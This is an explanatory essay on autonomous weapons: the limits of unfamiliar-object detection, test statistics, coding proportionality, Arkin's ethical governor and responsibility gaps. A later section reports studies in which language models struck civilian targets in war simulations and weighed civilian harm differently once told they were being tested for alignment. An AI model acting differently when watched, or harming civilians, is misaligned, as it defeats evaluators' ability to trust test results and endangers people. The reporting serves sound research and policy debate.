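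Not all target-recognition software has these problems. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another. A combine harvester won't set off the Harpy, for example, because harvesters don't transmit like radars.

Bode and Watts want states to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions, because it may make strikes harder to predict and explain. A ban would prevent errors like the one with the cat, but it would not remove unknown unknowns, since an engineer who writes rules by hand also covers only the cases they thought of. However, a crew can usually work out what will trigger a simple rule, which helps them decide where to use the weapon.

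### Detecting that something is unfamiliar

An obvious remedy is to have the program flag inputs unlike its training data, and researchers have tried several ways to do this. Uncertainty estimates measure how reliable an answer is, for example by training several networks separately and comparing their answers. However, networks trained on the same images may all make the same mistake. Open-set recognition lets the program answer "none of these". Out-of-distribution detection tests whether an input comes from the same kind of data as the training examples, often by measuring how far it lies from them.

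When Zhang and colleagues gave their detector the extra answer "not known", it almost entirely stopped giving unfamiliar objects the wrong names. But it kept only the 100 highest-scoring detections in each image, and patches of background scored higher as "not known" than real objects did, so it reported only 0.52% of the unfamiliar objects. The background probably scored higher because an empty patch of grass resembles none of the known objects, whereas a zebra at least resembles a horse.

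The improved detector ranked detections by how well each box seemed to fit an object, whatever the object was. Across three sets of tests, it found between 29.8% and 43.5% of unfamiliar objects. This was the best result in every test, but the detector still missed more than half of those objects.

The program also tried to put each unfamiliar object into a broader group, such as "animal" for a zebra. This could help a weapon, because "some kind of vehicle" and "some kind of animal" call for different responses. In the test with the largest number of known classes, it found and correctly grouped about 27% of unfamiliar objects.

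*Hyperbolic Geometry for Open-World Object Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that detectors working from aerial images often mistake unfamiliar objects for background or for similar known objects, because many are variants of something familiar. A new type of destroyer, for example, is still a warship. For a weapon, the dangerous case might be a former warship that now serves as a hospital ship, which the detector could mistake for a warship still in service.

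Li and colleagues' method represents each object as a point inside a ball. Objects that the program classifies with high confidence lie near the edge, and doubtful ones lie near the centre. The program labels an object unknown if it stands out from the background but its point is near the centre. They report that the method found more unknown objects than earlier methods did on three collections of aerial and satellite images.

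Such results can mislead, because a detector could find every unknown object by labelling everything unknown. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) therefore limits each detector to 100 detections per image when comparing them. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) identifies a different problem with AUROC, a common score that is 1 for a program that separates familiar from unfamiliar perfectly and 0.5 for one that guesses at random. AUROC covers only the objects that the detector marked, so it did not reflect the failure when a detector trained on road scenes missed the main unfamiliar object in some test pictures. A weapon whose detector has an excellent AUROC could therefore still overlook a school bus beside its target.

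Even perfect detection of unfamiliar objects would not solve the command-post case, because an ordinary detector already recognizes people, doors and rifles. Nobody foresaw their arrangement, with armed guards leading frightened people into a building that a missile is about to hit.

### When such detection can be learned

In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked under what conditions a training method can be sure to succeed. Every training example is familiar. In use, a share α of the inputs is unfamiliar, and nobody knows α beforehand. The overall error of a rule for telling them apart is

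(1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on unfamiliar inputs).

Detection is learnable if some method, given enough training examples, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest overall error that any available rule could achieve. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration.

Fang and colleagues proved that this requires a single rule to do about as well on both kinds of input as the best separate rule does on each. The condition can fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose a program has learned from pictures of military buses, and civilian buses look identical. A rule that accepts every bus makes no errors on military buses, and a rule that rejects every bus makes none on civilian ones, but no single rule avoids both kinds of error. If 30% of the buses are civilian, the best rule accepts them all and is wrong 30%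 of the time. If 80% are civilian, the best rule rejects them all and is wrong 20% of the time. The program can't learn what share of buses are civilian from more pictures of military ones.

They also proved that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because a limited set of examples leaves open many possible boundaries between them. But they showed that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images have clearly different content and style. They advised that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reached the same conclusion for AUC (also called AUROC), the chance that a familiar input gets a higher familiarity score than an unfamiliar one.

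Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. The earlier definition of learnability sets one limit on the number of training examples for all situations. They also consider a weaker definition, which lets the number needed vary between situations without a common limit. Under this definition, detection is learnable if there is some minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but a mere absence of overlap is still not enough. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that existing methods may work reasonably well because real data often have helpful properties of this kind.

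These theorems rule out general guarantees, but they don't show that detection will fail on a particular battlefield. There is probably a wide gap between the sonar signals of a submarine and a merchant ship. There may be no gap between an army lorry and a civilian lorry of the same make, and an enemy who knows which features the weapon uses to identify targets has a strong reason to close any gap.

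### Can newer models fill the gap, and can a weapon carry them?

Vision-language models learn from large collections of pictures paired with text. One type, the open-vocabulary detector, takes a picture and a list of words and marks the objects that match. It can look for a school bus even if nobody labelled school buses during training.

Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five open-vocabulary detectors on 3,592 aerial and satellite images containing 86,558 objects of 80 kinds. The best, OWLv2, found 24.7% of the objects. It made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 false ones, so more than two-thirds of its detections were wrong.

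Another detector, Grounding DINO, found only 218 objects when Tsourveloudis gave it all 80 names at once. It did much better when he gave it only the names of objects that were in each picture, but nobody can supply such a list to a weapon flying towards an uncertain scene. With "Aerial view of" before each name, 92.6% of its detections were correct, but it found only 2.3% of the objects.

Results also varied greatly between image collections. On a score that combines accuracy and completeness, where 1 is perfect, they ranged from 0.53 to 0.12. The collections differ in difficulty as well as in camera and viewpoint, so distribution shift probably explains only part of the difference.

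Developers can improve on these results. The detectors had been trained mostly on photographs taken from the ground, and Tsourveloudis deliberately did not retrain them. A military developer with a large archive of aerial images would surely do better, at least for objects in the archive.

A large missile could plausibly carry a model the size of the five tested, although its computer may be slower than the one used in the tests, and power and cooling are limited. The five models have between 26 million and 435 million adjustable numbers. At two bytes each, the largest would need less than a gigabyte of memory. OWLv2 processed 8.5 images a second. At that rate, it would process about 357 images in the missile's last 42 seconds, and the missile would fly 28 metres between images. A small drone would be more likely to need one of the two fastest models, which scored below 4% on the combined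 measure, against OWLv2's 27.6%.

Larger multimodal models can describe a scene without being given a list of words. This narrows the gap considerably, because a model could report that armed men are leading people through a door even if nobody had thought to look for that. Tsourveloudis notes, however, that large models have often been worse than specialised detectors at locating small objects from the air. The largest models also run in data centres, so a missile could use them only through its data link, which may fail when it is most needed.

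The missile would still need a rule for acting on the description. A broad instruction to stop at any sign of civilians could cover many events that nobody listed, including the vaccination clinic, provided that the camera captured someone arriving. If the children were already inside when the building came into view, the model would have no sign of them to describe. Whether software could also weigh those lives against the value of the target is a separate question.

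### What test results can support

Good test scores can be misleading even when nothing unexpected happens. Suppose a detector, like the recognition program described earlier, finds 95% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles are launchers, it will flag 19 launchers and about 20 other vehicles, so slightly more than half its alarms will be wrong.

A second check would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 launchers and fewer than one of the 20 other vehicles. But if the second check uses the same software and a similar picture, it will probably repeat the first check's mistakes, such as identifying a lorry carrying pipes as a launcher.

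The 2% figure also comes from tests, and distribution shift can change it. If the pipes raise the false alarm rate to 10%, the detector will wrongly flag 98 vehicles, and only about 16% of its alarms will be right. The detector's confidence scores may not reflect the change.

Tests provide little evidence about rare failures. A weapon that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of passing 300 tests in a row. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect record in 300 tests is therefore still compatible with a failure rate near 1%, which would mean an average of ten failures in 1,000 attacks. To show by the same standard that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an army would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

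Tests are a good guide to real use only if they resemble it, and even then they can miss rare dangers. If a dangerous condition arises in one flight out of 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it never arises in 300 randomly chosen test flights. If testers fly only over a desert range, they will never meet a problem peculiar to city streets, however many flights they make. Engineers can build tests around dangers they have thought of, such as smoke or crowds, but they don't know which tests would reveal an unknown unknown.

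### Learning from failures in use

Kwik concludes that some failures will show only in use, however carefully an army tests its weapons. In his hypothetical example, drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the software misidentifies people wearing a traditional clothing pattern when they are viewed from a particular angle. The army had tested the drones on typical local clothing but not from that angle. Each platoon sees only its own incident and could easily dismiss it as an accident.

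Many states review a weapon again if it changes. The current American directive, for example, requires a new review if an autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended surroundings change substantially. In Kwik's case, the army learned of a fault that had been there all along. Neither the drone nor its surroundings had changed, so most existing rules would not require another review.

His remedy is to keep assessing the weapon throughout its use, with legal approval remaining provisional. Staff would actively look for civilian harm after attacks and share reports between platoons and with senior officers. Commanders would then change how they use the weapon before the next attack, without waiting for a full technical explanation.

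Kwik wants commanders to act on the broadest plausible explanation. If reports show only that the drones keep hitting local civilians, a commander could stop using the drones or send them only where no civilians are present. It would be unreasonable to keep using them and only check for people in distinctive clothes, because nobody has confirmed that the clothes are the cause.

Kwik calls these hidden faults "known unknowns". The term is right in that armies know such faults exist, but each one is an unknown unknown until somebody notices it. Kwik acknowledges that his proposal can't protect the first victims, and he presents it as good practice rather than a binding legal duty.

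It also depends on people looking for mistakes. Kwik cites research which found that American assessments after strikes were often incomplete and focused on whether the attack had achieved its military aim. He suggests that weapons should record what their sensors detect and how the software responds. A drone that destroys itself would have to transmit this record before impact.

The proposal seems most useful for drones that an army flies every day, because the army can learn from each day's mistakes before the next day's flights. It is much less useful on the first night of a war. When US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, they had little time to learn from one strike before launching the next. A crew that fires only a few cruise missiles a year may also never see the same failure twice.

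### People are surprised too

People don't foresee everything either, as defenders of autonomous weapons can point out. NATO's pilots did not expect the train at Grdelica, and the team in Kabul did not notice a child who was visible on its video. The useful comparison is therefore how well people and machines cope once something unexpected happens.

One important advantage people have is that they can use knowledge nobody selected for the task. At Djakovica, someone objected that Serb forces did not usually travel in such large convoys, and no one had to program a rule about convoy size for that to happen. Similarly, a person who saw nurses carrying cool boxes into the command post might wonder whether there was a clinic inside, but a program that matched outlines could not use that clue.

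This advantage is unreliable. The objection at Djakovica came about an hour and a half after the bombing began. Tired people miss things, and people who expect a militant tend to see one. Software that flags unfamiliar objects could help, but only if the operator takes the warnings seriously. The case for people would be stronger if researchers had compared trained operators with current software on the same unexpected aerial scenes. The cat experiment suggests that people and machines make different mistakes, which is a good reason to use both when there is time.

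Identical machines also tend to fail in the same ways. Kwik notes that when one drone malfunctions, commanders should assume that every drone with the same algorithm has the same fault, even if their own drones have worked perfectly.

Suppose 100 crews each have an independent 1% chance of mistaking a group of farmers for soldiers. On average one crew makes the mistake, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 drones share the same software, which has a 1% chance of misidentifying the farmers because of their clothes. The average is still one mistake, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 drones make it at once. An army that looks only at the average error rate would consider the crews and the drones equally safe.

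Human errors are not fully independent either. Crews share training, briefings and databases, and at Minab one outdated record would have misled anyone who relied on it. But crews differ in experience and in what they notice, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

Using the same software on every drone becomes an advantage once somebody has found the fault. Engineers can correct it on every drone within days, while retraining 100 crews takes much longer and some will forget the lesson. The army needs to find the fault early, so it has good reason to try new software on a few drones before installing it on all of them. It could also use programs from different developers, so that one pattern of cloth is less likely to fool every drone. This would help less if the developers had trained their programs on the same images.

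## Whether weighing harm against advantage can be programmed

Suppose the missile in the command-post case never misidentifies a target, detects every person its camera can see, and accurately estimates the odds that walls hide others. Its program would still have to turn those facts into the right decision about whether to strike.

### The simplest rule

Let *p* be the probability that the target is valid, *V* the value of a correct strike and *H* the harm of a wrong one. If calling off the strike counts as zero, continuing is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H* on average. This is positive only when

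*p* > *H*/(*V* + *H*).

If *H* is nine times *V*, *p* must exceed 0.9, so the missile continues when *p* is 0.92 and turns away when it is 0.88. The rule fits in one line of code, and it sensibly requires more certainty when a mistake would be worse.

However, the rule needs *V* and *H* on a common scale, so somebody must decide how many civilian deaths would cancel out the benefit of destroying the command post. The commander in the earlier example would accept ten at most, so *H* is nine times *V* for a mistaken strike that kills 90 people. Another officer might accept 30, and a better camera wouldn't resolve their disagreement. For that officer, *H* would be three times *V* and the threshold would fall to 75%.

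The rule also treats both values as fixed. If the post starts directing an assault at minute 50 and *V* doubles, the threshold drops to 82%. If most of the staff have left and *V* falls to a tenth, it rises to 99%. The missile's camera would probably not detect either change.

Finally, the rule needs a complete list of outcomes, but it includes only a correct strike and a wrong one. A strike on a working command post with hostages inside hits a valid target but also kills the hostages. Suppose *p* is 95%, so the missile continues under the rule, but there is also a one-in-four chance that 40 hostages are inside. At the commander's exchange rate, the ten expected deaths cancel out the whole value of the post, so turning away is clearly better.

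The formula also omits the option of waiting. If ten minutes of circling would remove all doubt and reduce the strike's value by only a tenth, an immediate strike would be better only when *p* was above about 98.9%. Programmers can add hostages and waiting to the formula only because somebody has thought of them.

### Why legal proportionality is not this formula

The word "excessive" in the proportionality rule does not simply mean "greater", and the treaty gives no rate for converting civilian harm and military advantage into a common unit. The military advantage (*V*) must be "concrete and direct", so a commander can't raise it by adding the propaganda value of a successful strike.

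The formula would also permit some attacks that the law forbids. For example, an empty house might have a 10% chance of being an ammunition store. If the harm of wrecking a family's home is set at a tenth of the value of destroying the store, the formula permits an attack when that chance is above about 9%, so the missile continues. But the house is very probably civilian, and the attacker must presume that it is. Other strikes would satisfy the formula but be unlawful because the attacker could feasibly wait until fewer people were there.

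The ICRC holds that only people may make legal judgements about an attack, but Jensen cites another legal scholar, Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the law's focus on humans as merely a product of its history. The differences between the law and the formula rule out one crude program, but they leave open whether another program could apply the legal test.

One can reject the formula and still defend autonomous weapons. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) observe that earlier defenders of these weapons appealed to good consequences. Simpson and Müller instead argue from just war theory, in which an act is not right simply because its benefits outweigh its harms.

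### The argument that nobody can codify moral judgement

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, make a broader case against leaving such decisions to machines. One of their two arguments runs roughly as follows:

1. Deciding rightly whom to kill in war takes moral judgement.
2. No list of rules can capture moral judgement, because it takes judgement to tell when a rule applies and when to make an exception.
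3. A machine can only follow the rules in its program.
4. So a machine will sometimes make moral mistakes, even when it has all the facts.

Philosophers from rival schools support the claim about rules. Purves and his co-authors cite the utilitarian John Stuart Mill, who thought human affairs too complicated for rules without exceptions. In the command-post case, programmers might start with "abort if more than ten civilians would die". They would soon want an exception for a post directing an assault that will kill hundreds, and then another for an assault that is already failing. The software would then need judgement to tell whether the assault was failing.

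The claim that machines cannot weigh harm against advantage looks much weaker than it did in 2015. *Should we stop killer robots* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) reconstructs the argument as depending on the idea that someone must program the weapon to replicate human moral judgement. But a network trained on thousands of officers' decisions might learn to weigh harm against advantage without anyone writing explicit rules.

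The network's judgement may still be poor, because the officers will have disagreed with one another and made mistakes, and the network may have learned to rely on something that was common in approved strikes but wasn't the reason for approving them. But the reliability of a machine's judgement then has to be tested by experiment, whereas the argument was meant to settle it in advance.

### The argument from the right reasons

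The other argument in Purves and colleagues applies even to a machine that always makes the right choice. They claim that anyone who kills should do so for the reasons that justify the killing. Acting for a reason requires some attitude towards it, such as believing that a person is a threat and that this matters. They hold that machines have no such attitudes, so a machine that kills a lawful target doesn't do so for the right reasons, and that this counts against deploying it.

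Purves and colleagues compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who feels nothing about the lives he takes, and also consider a soldier who fights out of racial hatred. Even if both killed only lawful targets, most people would object to an army that recruited such soldiers on purpose. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that some sociopaths end up in armies anyway, but distinguish accepting a small number as unavoidable from deploying large numbers as a policy.

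One objection is that ordinary soldiers often kill out of fear or anger, or because they were ordered to. If armies may still deploy them, poor reasons alone can't be enough to rule out a machine. Purves and colleagues don't claim that they are, and they accept that much better results could outweigh their own objection to such machines. They concede that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would in that respect be a moral improvement on an ordinary one, even though, of the two, only the more advanced mine would choose whom to kill.

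Results seem to matter more here, since the hostages in the command post would care far more about whether the missile turned away than about why. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the Blog of the APA, argues that there are strong moral reasons to keep developing these weapons, but it does not endorse their use.

It is also unclear whether the argument applies only to autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a later paper by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, considers whether such concerns differ from those about long-distance weapons that people guide. A crew attacking a command post from 900 km away has reasons for the attack but may know nothing about the individuals inside.

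### Ronald Arkin's ethical governor

Before this debate, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had tried to put the rules into software. With US Army funding, he and two colleagues designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each attack proposed by a robot's other software before the robot can carry it out. They named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

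The governor first checks a list of prohibitions, such as one against attacks near a cultural landmark, and blocks the attack if any applies. It then checks whether the rules of engagement for the mission require the attack, and blocks it if they don't. Next, it takes the most effective weapon and searches for the firing position that would cause the least "carnage". If the carnage is still too high for the importance of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the robot doesn't fire.

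Most of these steps are easy to program. Comparing carnage with the target's importance is not, because someone has to supply the limit, as with the threshold rule. The designers assumed that sensors would eventually be able to tell fighters from civilians accurately, and they tested a prototype only in simulation.

Arkin argued that a robot needs only to do better than soldiers, not to be perfect. He cited a US Army survey of troops returning from Iraq, which found permissive attitudes towards abuse and torture. According to an article from the Dakota Digital Academy, a drone built to his design would not have carried out the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, because it would have recognised the medical symbol on the roof and held its fire unless a human overrode it. That may be true if the drone's sensors could detect the symbol. But a ban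 on attacking a working hospital is one of the simplest rules to program, and following it would be little evidence of how well the governor would handle 40 hostages in a command post.

Arkin completed his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, in September 2009. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that "you never really know" what will happen to such a project after handing it in. In an interview with Robohub, he described a later version, an "intervening" governor for health care.

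### What language models do when they make the decision

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from text and do not need a list of rules like Arkin's. Several recent experiments have tested their military judgement.

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test of eight language models with 322 prompts that openly invited violations of the law of war, such as requests for advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused over 98%. But officers seldom ask outright for help with a war crime, so a model would usually have to notice the illegality in a plan that looks ordinary.

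*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked nine language models what to do in 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Three language models marked the answers using checklists written by experts in military law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, complied with the law in 92% of the decisions where a legal limit applied. The other five large models scored between 76% and 89%. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. Five of the nine models could reason at length before answering, which raised their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

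Three small models that ran on a laptop complied only 31% to 39% of the time. Compressing them heavily to save memory reduced this to between 7.5% and 14.5%. Before compression, they took about 30 seconds per decision. The missile in the command-post case has 42 seconds of useful video and needs about 7 seconds to turn clear, so with a 30-second decision, only the first 5 seconds of video could affect the outcome. The fastest compressed model needed 17 seconds, but it had the worst legal score.

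The three models that marked the answers were among the nine that wrote them, which may have raised their scores. The scenarios were in text, so the results don't show how well a model would judge from video. The scores date from early 2026, and newer small models may do much better.

The models' response to conflicting reports is more worrying. When the researchers replaced 40% of the information with contradictory reports, Claude's decision-quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. The models tended to follow one version and ignore the other, which would be dangerous at a headquarters that had just received a doubtful report of hostages.

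*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested language models in 90 simulated conflicts, where they acted for six countries and chose three actions per turn for 14 turns. Gemini-2.5 attacked at least one purely civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The average expected death toll from strikes on civilian or dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

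These results probably don't predict how a real military system would behave. The 30 available actions explicitly included strikes on hospitals and refugee camps, and the death tolls were rough averages from past events. The three models are also well behind current ones. The toll may have risen only because the simulated war was getting worse, but software that reassesses targets for hours would face the same pressure.

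In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), Chupilkin asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The scenarios set each of five factors, including the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, to low or high. Every model judged all 32 combinations ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added.

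The added sentence reduced average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models before the sentence was added, and civilian victims had the largest effect for 12 models afterwards. This was mainly because success and domestic support had less effect, while the average weight on civilian victims hardly changed.

In terms of the threshold rule, a sentence containing no information about the war changed the relative weights of *V* and *H*. An army could therefore approve a model based on how it weighs harm in tests, only for the model to weigh harm differently in use. The size of the effect may not carry over to missile strikes, because starting a war is a very different decision and "high" casualties could mean almost any number. Chupilkin also cautions that the results don't show the models were being deceptive.

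### The power to abort and the power to retarget

In Drinkall's simulations, the models chose whom to attack. A missile needs much less authority if its software can only abort a strike that a person has ordered. If the software can also retarget the missile, it can choose something else to hit.

Suppose an army launches 1,000 missiles, and 50 are heading for targets that it should not strike. Software that can only abort strikes stops 30 of those 50, leaving 20 wrongful strikes, but also wrongly stops 95 of the 950 lawful ones. If the software can also select new targets for the 125 stopped missiles, and 10% of its selections are wrong, it adds about 12 wrongful strikes. If 24% are wrong, it adds 30, as many as it prevented.

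The codification argument is a much weaker objection to letting software abort a strike than to letting it choose a new target. A rule such as "turn away if guards are leading people inside" can be useful without capturing all of morality, because when it is wrong, the army mostly just misses a lawful strike. To choose a new target well, the software would have to establish that the object is military, that the expected harm is acceptable and that the commander would want to attack it. If its rules lacked a necessary exception, it could kill people whom the original strike would not have endangered.

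The argument from the right reasons also applies mainly to retargeting. If the missile turns away from the command post, it kills nobody there, so there is no killing that needs a reason. If it continues, it carries out an attack that a person had reasons to order, although those reasons may be out of date. But if the missile selects another building by itself, no person has considered whether there is a good reason to kill the people inside.

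Li and colleagues also tested how well models could judge plans written by other models, a task close to deciding whether to abort. On a sample of 27 scenarios, five models agreed with human experts 89% of the time when they used the experts' checklists and 71% of the time without them. The published percentages imply that 14 of the plans were unlawful, and that each model missed one to three of these with a checklist and four to six without one. The sample is very small, but it suggests that written rules can help even a system that has learned to judge without them.

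Aborting a strike can still cause harm. Troops who were relying on it may die if the missile turns away, and the missile has to come down somewhere. If the software chooses where, it is again choosing what to hit, so people should select a safe area in advance. A missile that can switch by itself to one of its stored alternative targets is an intermediate case. People chose those targets for good reasons, but the software would have to establish that those reasons still applied.

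Even software that can only abort needs to interpret what it detects. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents, language models that plan their own steps and use other tools. In one example, a commander tells an agent that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and asks it to find out which. The agent can choose which sensors to use, how to reconcile conflicting reports and when to stop and ask a person. Davidovic argues that leaving these choices to the agent displaces human judgement and makes some of these agents unsuitable for lethal operations.

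A misreading is less worrying in a missile that can only abort, because it would either cancel a lawful strike or fail to stop one that a person had already ordered. It is more serious at headquarters, where an agent that combines intelligence reports might recommend the target. If the agent mistook a school for a barracks and the missile used the same model, the missile might well repeat the mistake and continue the strike.

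## Who is responsible for a choice made after launch

Suppose the missile in the command-post case continues and kills all 40 hostages. The engineer who designed its engine is causally responsible for their deaths, because her work helped bring them about, but nobody would blame her. A person is morally responsible for a harm if it is fair to blame them for it, or at least to demand an explanation. A person or state is legally responsible when the law attaches a consequence to what they did, such as prison for a soldier or compensation owed by a state.

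Blame usually requires both control and knowledge. The person must have been able to do something else that would have made a difference, and must have known the relevant facts or been in a position where they should have known them. An officer who reads about the hostages at minute 45 but cannot contact the missile lacks control. If the missile has a working data link but nobody reports the hostages, the officer has control but does not know about them.

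### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) uses a candle to illustrate a simple rule for assigning responsibility for ordinary machines. The person who lit the candle is responsible if it burns normally and sets fire to a house, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. The user can control the candle because everyone knows what it is supposed to do.

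Matthias argues that this rule fails for machines that keep learning while in use. He imagines a vehicle on Mars that learns from its own camera images which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. A radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, so the technician on Earth could not have steered the vehicle away in time. The programmer can say that the learning method was sound and that the vehicle learned the mistake on Mars. According to Matthias, nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them.

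Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this idea to war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, knowing that they want to surrender. With some simplification, the combined argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over it and could foresee it.
2. When a weapon makes its own choice after launch, no person has control over that choice or can foresee it.
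3. The weapon itself can't be blamed.
4. So nobody can be blamed for the choice.
5. But someone ought to answer for every death in war.

A harm of this kind creates a responsibility gap, which means that someone ought to answer for it but no person meets the conditions of responsibility. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

He argues that respect for the dead requires someone to answer for killing them. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in any war, but he objects to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible.

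Sparrow also concedes that weapons which merely act without immediate human control, such as fire-and-forget missiles, raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. Later discussions often leave this out. His argument is about future machines that form their own goals and learn from experience, and a missile that matches a building's outline is far from such a machine. But others have applied the idea more widely. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), for instance, finds responsibility gaps in the use of AI agents, because no user, developer or deployer has complete control over what the agents do.

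### Control over the risk

A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it leaves the road, but people blame him for continuing to drive an hour earlier, when he noticed he was tired and could still have stopped. Some philosophers make the same point about commanders. Even if commanders can't determine which target a weapon will choose, they control whether anyone in the area is exposed to it.

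A commander can't foresee that this particular missile will mistake hostages for soldiers at minute 61, but anyone who uses recognition software knows that it sometimes makes mistakes.

This is a good reply to the claim that nobody had control. It shows that the commander must answer for taking the risk, and deserves blame if the risk was reckless. But if the risk was small and well worth taking, the commander did nothing wrong, and there is still nobody to blame for the deaths.

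Sparrow considers a version of this reply. He agrees that an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and is responsible if they do. But he thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a machine really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be punished for decisions that somebody or something else made. He compares such machines to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to be blamed for them.

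The comparison with children probably works against him. Simpson and Müller point out that Joseph Kony, leader of the Ugandan rebel group the Lord's Resistance Army, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the group's child soldiers, because they armed the children and led them into the killing. Even when a task is legitimate, it is negligent to give it to someone who isn't competent to do it, just as it is negligent to let a learner driver take a car out alone. By the same reasoning, an officer who sends out a weapon that isn't good enough at choosing targets is responsible for what it hits.

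### Answering for subordinates

Armed forces already hold commanders responsible for things they did not personally do. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, gives the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The Navy relieves her of command because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail the ship safely without her. Filler argues that a commander can delegate a task to software but not the responsibility for it, and that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice.

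The captain's case is helpful, but losing a command is very different from going to prison. A navy can fairly make a captain's career depend on what her crew does, because she accepted the post on those terms, but convicting her of killing someone would be much less fair. The crew members who caused the collision can also be blamed for their part in it. If software makes the mistake, there are no such crew members to blame, and it isn't obvious that their share of the blame should pass to the captain.

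Under other proposals, someone would agree beforehand to take the blame. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility. Chomanski (2023), in *A Moral Bind?*, discusses a similar proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, under which an army could use an autonomous weapon only if someone accepted responsibility for its actions in advance.

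An arrangement like this would give the hostages' families a named general to question, and give the general a strong reason to ask how well the missile had performed in tests. But promising to take the blame would not make a careful general guilty. The general could reasonably be required to explain, apologise and resign, but imprisoning them for an unforeseeable fault would be the unfairness that worries Sparrow.

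### Blaming the machine

Few people think the missile itself could take the blame. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes that an AI system has no legal personality, intent or capacity. Sparrow argues on moral grounds that blame makes sense only for something that could be punished, and that punishment requires suffering of a kind other people would take seriously. An army could dismantle a faulty drone, but a grieving family would not see this as justice. If engineers built a machine that could suffer in this way, its death in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be little point in sending it in a soldier's place.

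The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* considers whether punishing robots could make sense. Retraining a program so that it stops making a mistake would be a repair, though one might call it punishment. The army should carry out this repair whether or not anyone deserves blame.

### An acceptable rate of failure

Simpson and Müller deny that nearly autonomous weapons create Sparrow's responsibility gap, but they accept that there is a smaller one. In their example, engineers design a bridge to withstand certain loads and floods, and officials check the design. If the bridge collapses under a normal load because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it is marked for five tonnes and a driver takes a seven-tonne lorry over it, the driver is to blame. But if a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, there may be nobody to blame, because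 making it stronger would have taken resources that could do more good elsewhere.

The tolerance level is the degree of reliability required of an autonomous weapon. Public authorities have to set it, engineers have to build the weapon to meet it, and commanders have to use the weapon only in the conditions the level covers. Anyone who fails in their part is blameworthy for the resulting deaths. If everyone does their part and the weapon still kills a civilian, it is possible that nobody is blameworthy.

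Simpson and Müller set two conditions for accepting this. The risk to civilians must be lower than with an all-human force, and as low as is technologically feasible. In the earlier example, software that could call off attacks cut wrongful strikes from 50 to 20 per 1,000 missiles, which meets the first condition. But if a data link would reduce the number to 12, an army that leaves it out fails the second condition.

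A policy that reduces average risk can still be unfair. Simpson and Müller discuss one that lowers the risk for 19 million people but at least doubles it for another million. It would save lives overall, but they regard it as morally objectionable because it puts some people in more danger for the benefit of others. The same problem arises with weapons whose errors are concentrated on one group, like the drones in Kwik's example that misidentified people wearing a traditional clothing pattern. Such drones could kill fewer civilians in total and still make life more dangerous for people who wear those clothes, and those people would have a good reason to object.

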